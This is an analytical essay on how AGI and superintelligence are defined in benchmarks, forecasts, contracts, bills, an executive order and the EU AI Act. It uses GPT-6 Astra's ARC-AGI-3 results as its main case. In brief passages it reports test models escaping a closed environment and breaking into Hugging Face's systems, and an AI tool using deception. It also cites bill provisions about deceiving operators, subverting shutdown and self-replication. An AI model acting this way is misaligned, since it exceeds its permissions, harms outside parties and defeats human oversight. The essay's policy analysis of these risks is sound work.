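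They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons that psychologists had trained to pick out photographs with people in them succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason abstractly. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same reliability ratings as human judges but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still classified the source confidently. That difference would matter to anyone who relied on the models' judgment.

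Other parts of the reply are weaker evidence about late 2026. It cites estimates of AI's economic effects from 2023 to 2025, which depend on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. It also describes current models as brittle in new situations, but Astra has since worked out unfamiliar games without instructions. In gleem's thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum user quotes a post in which Gary Marcus himself notes reports that Astra is "a genuine advance". He was pleased that the model builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he has promoted for years.

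Marcus still rejected Huang's announcement, saying it offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of changing his standard for AGI. It notes that he helped write the Hendrycks definition but now refers to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The charge is fair if he is treating both as definitions of AGI, though both sides in this dispute have changed their standards.

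Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts more weight on the physical world. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, but no car could yet drive itself everywhere a person can, and no robot came close to an eight-year-old, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. Some readers answered that driverless cars already carry paying customers, and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's facts about robots count against claims of AGI only under the few definitions that include physical tasks.

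Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. The gaps he cited included models' inability to use computers well and to keep learning after training. Astra seems to have narrowed the gap in computer use, but its skill with spreadsheets has little bearing on whether it can keep learning.

Walsh would be amazed if Astra matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and expects it to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Chen and colleagues could accept this and reply that no person has every human capability either. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney also denies the claim, telling Information Age that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to support it. If she is right, it would also be hard to defend a confident claim that AGI has not been reached.

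### ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's two scores

Much of the excitement about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests how well a system learns something new. It consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It judges how efficiently an AI plays each level by comparison with the median number of actions among the players who finished. A system that finishes a level by trying everything therefore scores badly.

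ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra scored 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, it scored 99.9%. The main difference is what the model can remember between turns:

- **Standard:** Astra carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down.
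- **Provider Adapter:** The software also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

Memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster on the games solved with both harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

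TNW's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes a bit far. The article rightly objects to people comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. But Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the model also improved greatly.

The better score for measuring Astra's intelligence depends on what counts as the system. The human players could remember their own thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. But the Standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to keep, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

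ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The foundation called this a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have fixed rules and clear endings, while the real world is far more open-ended. It had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% and two other companies' models above 97%, so the test no longer distinguishes the leading models.

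### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions with detailed criteria. For "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns using common sense, do well on the SAT mathematics section, and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. For the "first general AI system", it must pass a harder two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write working code, and control a robot that assembles a model car.

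In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed forecasts of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported a median forecast of 2050 from its expert panel, using a definition that requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Chen and colleagues, who use a looser standard, would put the date in the past.

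The four years between the Metaculus dates are probably due to their different criteria, since both dates come from the same site and similar numbers of forecasters. The further 18 years to the institute's median are harder to interpret, because different people made that forecast and their median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Both sets of forecasts also predate Astra. A Metaculus date also partly predicts when somebody will run the required tests, which could be well after a system could pass them.

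The wording of a survey question alone can shift forecasts of AGI by decades. *Definitional alignment* cites survey medians of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, but the dates are 69 years apart. A regulator who hears that experts expect AGI in a certain year should therefore check which question they were asked.

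### Six definitions applied to one model

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 and finds that the claim is supported only under a performance-based definition. Under an economic definition, the claim is undecided because there is a lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, so others might get different results. The table below applies a similar test to GPT-6 Astra.

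| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad competence of the kind individual people have | Yes | They judged earlier models to qualify, and Astra is more capable |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous, better than humans at most economically valuable work | Undecided | OpenAI showed Astra doing office work, design and coding, but Axios cautions that its performance on such work in the real world remains to be seen |
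| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI: median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Undecided | Astra's results cover selected tasks, with no comparison across most of them |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten cognitive domains | Undecided | GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new memories; Astra would need to have closed every gap |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | No | 62.7% on the harness that ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to master |
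| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | No | The criteria include assembling a model car with a robot, which Astra has not shown it can do |

More testing could change most of these entries. A thorough comparison with skilled adults would decide the Morris row, and a better robot might change the Metaculus row. But even if every row were correct, the answers could differ, because a model can meet Chen and colleagues' standard without meeting ARC Prize's.

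### Whether to drop the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides value judgments about which abilities matter. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead of AGI and to involve more people in choosing them.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AGI is not an event comparable to the explosion of a nuclear weapon, which immediately showed everyone that the weapon worked. If it were, people should not have to debate whether it has happened. They expect no sudden change when AI reaches some level of ability, because economic effects depend on firms adopting the technology, which takes decades. An announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments little to act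 on.

The Astra launch supports that last point. OpenAI restricted access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities because Astra had crossed a cybersecurity threshold. Brockman's opinion that it was AGI did not trigger any action.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about harm, because a model can cause harm before customers adopt it. METR warns that AI may speed up AI research before it reaches AGI, and developers can use a model for that work without waiting for customers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These examples support watching for particular abilities more than they support waiting for AGI.

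Morris and colleagues defend the term by dividing it into levels, so that not everything depends on a single moment of arrival. *Definitional alignment* also argues for keeping it, because companies and governments already make decisions that depend on it, and someone will define it whether or not researchers approve. The paper proposes that public institutions be able to adopt a definition, check claims against it and revise it openly. An institution that did this could choose any definition in the table above, but it would have to justify the choice by the rule's purpose, since Astra's test results don't favour one definition over another.

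## AGI and superintelligence as legal terms in bills, orders and contracts

Legislators in Washington and London, the US president and two technology companies have used the term "AGI" or "superintelligence" in legal texts. Anyone drafting such a text has to define the term and settle who decides whether a system qualifies, by what test, and at what stage of its development or use. Most of these drafters put the most effort into the definition and left at least one of the other questions open.

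### AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contract term years before legislators took an interest in it. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in the company's charter. The board could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI, even though there was no agreed test for it.

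Under a later agreement, OpenAI would reportedly have AGI once its systems could generate $100 billion in profits. This definition makes some sense between business partners, because Microsoft would get a return before it lost access. It would be useless as a safety threshold, because a model can be dangerous while it loses money.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced another arrangement. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The panel was a better choice of who should decide, but the announcement did not include a test for it to apply. In case the panel never reached a finding, the companies also agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration,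 its models would be subject to compute thresholds.

Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the AGI trigger in the 2025 terms with Microsoft was gone within a year. That left him free to suggest that the model might qualify as AGI, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports. Under the 2025 terms, formally declaring that the model was AGI would have put Microsoft's payments and research rights in question.

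### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), on 29 September 2025. They define artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of three characteristics:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
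2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It can "potentially" alter or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which would put humanity in grave danger.

The second characteristic only requires a system to match people, which is a much lower standard than the usual meaning of superintelligence. The other two narrow the definition by adding autonomy and danger. A tester would have trouble applying the third, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" make it hard to rule out any system that can edit software.

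The definition's vagueness matters little because a developer's duties depend on training compute instead. A developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. Anyone who failed to do so could not deploy the system and would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer becomes subject to the bill by "taking steps to initiate a training run", so its duties can begin before there is a model to test.

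Superintelligence appears later, as a subject for the programme to study. Officials would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization". The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight for Congress to decide on, and would update the plan every year.

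A vague term is acceptable for this purpose, since officials can study something before they can define it precisely. But the bill would not stop a developer from deploying a superintelligent system, because it requires developers to participate in the tests and provide information but does not require their systems to pass. The programme would also exclude a system with all three characteristics if it took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

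The Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the programme covers, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This guards against an official expanding or gutting the programme alone, but a deadlocked Congress could leave the compute figure in place long after it became outdated.

Hawley and Blumenthal also list the kinds of incident the tests should look for, such as deceiving operators or subverting a shutdown mechanism. Some of the list is extremely broad. For example, a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators" counts as a loss-of-control scenario, which, read literally, would include most software bugs. Researchers can cope with too many reports of minor faults, but the same wording would be unworkable in a ban.

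Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, still had it at the committee stage in June 2026.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) with draft treaty text in an appendix. It defines superintelligence as "AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The agreement would postpone the development of superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The institute argues for acting even without certainty that superintelligence would cause human extinction, and asks how governments should respond if the chance were "only" 10%.

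The treaty uses "all cognitive tasks" only to describe the outcome it is supposed to prevent. If a ban relied on the phrase, a system that beat people at everything except one obscure task would be legal. The treaty's binding rules instead limit training compute and restrict dangerous AI research, including work on more efficient algorithms. Inspectors could apply the compute limit without deciding whether a system was superintelligent.

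The treaty probably separates the roles of its rules more clearly than any of the other texts. The research restrictions protect the compute limit, because a more efficient algorithm might let a developer build superintelligence without exceeding it. The restrictions would probably be harder to enforce than the limit, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on. If the compute limit were far too low, the treaty would block many harmless models for decades.

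### The UK bill and human authorities

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK parliament shortly before the American ban on superintelligence reached Congress. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's main definition. The bill would curb systems that can seriously damage the UK's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work.

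This wording does not mention human intelligence or require breadth, so it avoids arguments over which people and which tasks to use for comparison. It also covers systems that few people would call superintelligent. A program that could only disable military communications, but did so very well, might satisfy it. Sobel told parliament that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve and replicate itself and to resist being shut down. The quoted definition does not require any of those abilities.

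The phrase fits the purpose of a ban more closely than "smarter than humans" does. Under this bill, a system that outperformed every mathematician but could not interfere with the authorities would be of little concern, though it would come closer to meeting a test based on cognitive performance. Like "unfit to drive" in British drink-driving law, the definition states the danger directly and leaves somebody to judge whether it is present.

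The word "can" means that a court would not have to wait for the damage, but the judgment would be much harder than at the roadside because nobody can let an AI system attack the government as a test. Evaluators would have to infer the overall capability from smaller tests, such as whether a system can evade shutdown, copy itself to other computers or break into a secure network. They would then have to argue about how many of these abilities make a system a threat to the state.

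The drafters seem to have anticipated this. ControlAI explains in *UK ASI Draft Bill*, its page about the draft, that the bill would also "monitor and restrict the precursors" to superintelligent AI. Developers would probably deal more with the provisions on precursors than with the definition itself. The bill also creates criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, so a criminal court would make the final decision in a disputed case.

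As Pinsent Masons note, private members' bills very rarely become law in the UK, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the heaviest penalties. Sanders introduced their bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, pause work on other advanced systems, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

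The sponsors changed their definition before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. A system also qualified if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Much of this wording is the same as the second of three characteristics that Hawley and Blumenthal require, but Sanders and Casar did not require the other two.

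By 23 September the sponsors were describing an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The bill as introduced similarly covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

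The new wording makes a large difference. Suppose a model beats well-educated adults in two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten cognitive domains, matches them in four and does worse in the other four. The September summary would probably have banned it, because it matches or exceeds human performance in six domains, which is arguably "a broad range". The later wording would not ban it, because it exceeds human performance in only two domains, which is not "most". The model would have one of the three characteristics that Hawley and Blumenthal require.

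Even the later definition is far less demanding than the usual one. A system that was slightly better than people in six domains out of ten would be superintelligent under the bill, while other writers would call it AGI at most. Neither the summary nor the later phrase specifies which people the system is compared with. A current frontier model may well beat a typical adult in most domains but would do much worse against the leading expert in each.

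The bill's alternative definition is based on danger and covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early summary included systems that could disempower people by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The sponsors' press release of 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions only overthrowing it. Dropping "undermining" was sensible, because the word might have applied to a tool for writing political propaganda. The remaining definition is as hard to test as the British one, for the same reason.

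The new department would enforce the ban with advice from a board of scientists. Neither the summary nor the press release sets out a test for the department to use. It would monitor advanced systems throughout their lifetimes, and its tasks would include to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The sponsors evidently expect that officials might recognise a banned system only after somebody has built it. If that system could overthrow a government, it might be hard to destroy.

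A company that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the prison term would apply to people who recklessly breach certain provisions. This recklessness requirement would protect an engineer who had no reason to expect their work to cross the prohibited threshold. But much would depend on what a developer should have foreseen, and nobody has yet explained how to measure the threshold.

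#### Whether a current model has the precursor characteristics

The bill defines superintelligence and also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples: an AI system's capacity to aid the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Current frontier models seem to meet the first example or come very close. As described earlier, Anthropic conceded that a new model met the literal wording of its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but argued that the model did not pose the risk the threshold was meant to address. That defence might not work under a statute whose only test was whether the capacity existed.

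The second is easier to meet. A model needs very little sophistication to deceive a person, and a chatbot that can bluff in a card game has the capacity to do so. Pinsent Masons also mention a case outside games, from disclosures by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an AI tool used deception to achieve its objective.

The third depends on what counts as the system's functions. A model that writes software can rewrite parts of its own harness, such as its tools and stored instructions. It can't normally alter its own weights unless the developer lets it run training jobs. Casar has said the bill is aimed at "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. That would be a much higher standard than editing a configuration file. But the sponsors also say in their press release that current models "can automate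 research to build smarter AI", which suggests they think developers are already close to it.

So a current frontier model would very probably be illegal if any one characteristic were enough and the examples meant what they appear to mean. If the ban covered only models with all three, a current model's legality would depend on whether it had the third. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want to outlaw every capable chatbot. The full wording may have qualifications that the examples lack, and the department could set minimum levels for each capability.

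Accounts of the bill also differ on what happens to a system with these characteristics. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on such systems, while Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. This difference matters more than the exact wording of any characteristic, because a model that only triggered a warning would remain legal.

The label "precursor" is misleading for at least one item, weapons uplift. A program that could only design toxins would provide such uplift, but it would not be a step toward superintelligence. Weapons uplift belongs in a list of dangerous capabilities, and there are good reasons to restrict it whatever happens to AI in general.

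#### The separate pause

The pause has a different threshold. It applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the head of the new department would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not already released. After that, developers would need a charter from the department to build or sell them. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment.

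A company can work out whether the pause applies without knowing anything about superintelligence. The pause would also delay some useful work unless the bill made an exception. For example, a developer would have to wait to retrain a released model to refuse a newly discovered kind of misuse, because retraining is a modification. The end date is uncertain, because a government that disliked the new department could prolong the pause by failing to staff it.

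#### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The bill was unlikely from the start to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Trump administration opposes mandatory licensing of new models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, gave the sponsors credit but did not endorse the ban. He called for "a more measured approach".

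Around the time of the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, called for Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda "on day 1". The Standard reported that the House bill was with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill was with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce their bill, as would Hawley and Blumenthal, and either pair could rewrite their definition when they did.

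### The order that renamed AI

President Trump used "superintelligence" in a different sense, as a new name for AI. Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which he signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, reports and other non-statutory documents. For now, the new terms have the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3).

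That statute covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The order therefore applies "super intelligence", the name of the highest category, to the whole field of AI, including narrow systems such as spam filters.

The confusion began before Trump signed the order. In the week Sanders introduced the ban, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied as though Trump had meant AI too powerful to control. Common Dreams wrote that Trump apparently did not know the specialised meaning. If Congress passed the Sanders bill, the department's officials would enforce a ban on artificial superintelligence while calling everything they regulated Super Intelligence. The ban would keep its own definition because the order gives way to statutes, but the department's documents would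 be hard to follow.

The order has little legal effect so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it does not change any statute, impose obligations on private parties or carry a penalty. However, it gives the president's assistant for science and technology 60 days, until about 28 November 2026, to send the president a draft statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". The assistant must also assess whether the draft should alter or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and propose matching changes to other statutes.

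The order gives the drafters little guidance. Their definition has to reflect the capabilities described in its opening section, but the language there about systems that "amplify human ingenuity" and "unlock new forms of creativity" is broad enough to cover even a piano. If the drafters try to capture only frontier systems, they will face the same problems of breadth and comparison that Sanders and Casar faced. If they keep the current definition under a new name, they will avoid these problems, but the term won't distinguish an advanced system from a simple one.

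Only Congress can adopt the proposal. Arnold & Porter warn that adopting it could affect much more than the name, because other laws rely on the existing definition of artificial intelligence. A narrower definition might release some products from those laws, and a broader one might bring in others.

The order does not state whether the proposal will be public, so it could go to the president without anyone else seeing it. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), published after the midterm elections, covers a further attempt to spread the term. Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory, apparently for publicly traded companies. The article mentions no proposed definition. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, and companies could challenge it in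 court as compelled speech.

### What drafters add to a category

In all these texts except the executive order, which imposes no duty on developers, the drafters started with AGI or superintelligence and then added something easier to check.

| Text | Role of the category | Other lines | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, October 2025 | Ends some rights and payments | Compute thresholds and a 2030 end date | OpenAI declares and a panel verifies |
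| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A subject for study | 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy, then Congress |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The outcome to prevent | Compute limits and research restrictions | The governments that join |
| UK bill | Banned | Precursors | Criminal courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Banned | 10²⁵ operations and precursor characteristics | A new department, then the courts |
| Executive Order 14434 | A new name for all AI | None | Congress, if it adopts a definition |

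These five cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Sanders and Casar's early definition shares wording with Hawley and Blumenthal's, and ControlAI has been working with legislators in several countries. The UK bill also fits the pattern less well, because its published descriptions mention precursors but no compute threshold. The extra thresholds did not always replace the category either, since Sanders and Casar would still send people to prison for building superintelligence, whatever the system's training compute.

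Part of the reason is probably that the lines serve different purposes. A pause needs to apply to companies that are nowhere near superintelligence, so its drafters would need a broader measure even if everyone agreed on what superintelligence was. But this does not explain why Hawley and Blumenthal attached no duty to a definition they had worked out in such detail, or why OpenAI and Microsoft set a date for research rights that were supposed to end with AGI.

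The compute figures do not come from the definitions either. Both bills define superintelligence in similar language, but Hawley and Blumenthal's figure is ten times as high as Sanders and Casar's. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to stop work under Sanders and Casar's bill but would have no duties under Hawley and Blumenthal's.

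## "General-purpose" as a legal category in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, while the bills in Washington and London may never pass. The Act imposes duties on developers because their models are general. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of products by other companies. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

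This is a much lower standard than AGI because it requires breadth but not human-level ability. A model must perform its tasks "competently", but the Act does not compare it with any group of people. The model also doesn't have to act autonomously or keep learning after training. GPT-4 scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale for AGI, yet it easily counts as general-purpose. Stockfish does not count, even though it is superhuman at chess, because it lacks breadth.

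The company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is called its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. None of the duties involves testing for dangerous capabilities, so wrongly classifying a model as general-purpose mostly creates extra paperwork for its provider, which makes a loose definition easier to tolerate.

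### The 10²³ test

"Significant generality" is a standard, and developers wanted something closer to a rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that listing the required tasks was not feasible. The Commission, the EU's executive, instead treats a model as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP.
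- It can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It chose the compute figure as typical of a model with a billion parameters (weights) trained on a large amount of data. The draft figure was 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of the small models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The final figure therefore partly reflects whom the Commission wanted to regulate. The Stack reported that by July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level, and another 126 that might be.

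A model can have more than a billion parameters and still take fewer than 10²³ operations to train. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes two of the Commission's reference models. One had 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train, while the other had 1 billion and took 6.5 × 10²³. The first falls below the threshold of 10²³ operations, although a recital in the Act suggests that a model of its size, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general.

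The Commission can live with such cases because the test is only indicative. A model that passes it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, and a model that fails it can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines illustrate this with models that all took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Meets both conditions? | General-purpose? |
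|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on broad internet data | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Composes songs from text prompts | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | No | No |

The range of tasks, rather than compute, separates these models, so a developer has to use the Act's vague definition to classify them. The test is mainly useful for deciding when to check a model against that definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

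### The second tier, systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties, even if their models are open-source. They must evaluate the models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines set out how this works:

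1. Before the main training run, the provider estimates how much compute the model will use in total.
2. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider keeps track of its compute in case the total later passes the threshold.
3. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue in the meantime.
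4. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end. The provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

Safeguards don't take a model out of the systemic-risk tier. If a provider has trained its model to refuse requests for weapons advice, the Commission counts that as part of the required risk reduction. Keeping the model in the tier seems right, because safeguards can fail or be removed.

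The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Six months after designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

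The Act therefore defines the second tier by capability, but the test used in practice is compute. Suppose a developer trains a model that matches the best models with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. On the Commission's reading, the model belongs in the second tier as soon as it has those capabilities. But only the compute thresholds trigger a notification, so its provider doesn't have to notify anyone, and somebody at the Commission or on the panel would have to notice the model.

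The level of capability that counts as high-impact also rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission writes that the definition does not refer to "a fixed level of capabilities". Suppose one of the best models of 2025 could help a novice make a pathogen. By 2028 it might be far behind the newest models and no longer meet the definition, though it could help the novice just as much as before. A relative definition helps a regulator watch the leading developers, but it is a poor way to track a particular danger.

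The compute figure has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed while developers use more compute. More models will exceed 10²⁵ without being among the most advanced, so more providers will have grounds to contest the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists 10²⁵. That text includes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed other parts of the Act. The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure between that date and December 2026.

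### A biology model and a distilled model

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations on DNA and protein sequences, which can propose new proteins for a virus, would exceed the compute figure for the first tier but wouldn't generate language, images or video. Strings of genetic letters probably don't count as text, although the Commission counts computer code, because people can't use them to communicate or reason about other subjects. The closest of the Commission's examples is the weather model, which is not general-purpose.

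Designation can't fix this, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. It would first have to argue that predicting protein structures, designing proteins and interpreting genes amount to "a wide range of distinct tasks". That argument could find some support in a Commission Q&A reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), which states that a model that works in a single medium can still be general if the medium is flexible enough. But the examples in that passage are text, audio, images and video.

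Under the same Q&A, a model can still count as general-purpose after being specialised for one task. A chatbot with extra training in biology therefore stays covered as long as it remains versatile. The sequence model might be much better at designing a dangerous virus, yet its provider would have no duties under this part of the Act. Changing the compute figures would not fix this false negative, because the category itself excludes the model.

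A small language model distilled from a large one is broad enough to be general-purpose, but its training compute may be far too low for the second tier. How the Act treats it depends on who makes it.

If a provider distills its own large model into a smaller one, the Commission could treat the two as the same model, and the provider's duties for the large model would also cover the small one. The Commission counts everything a provider develops from the main training run onward as one model, and it mentions distillation when explaining why it reads "model" so broadly. A provider might reply that the small model is new because it had its own training run, and the guidelines don't clearly settle the point.

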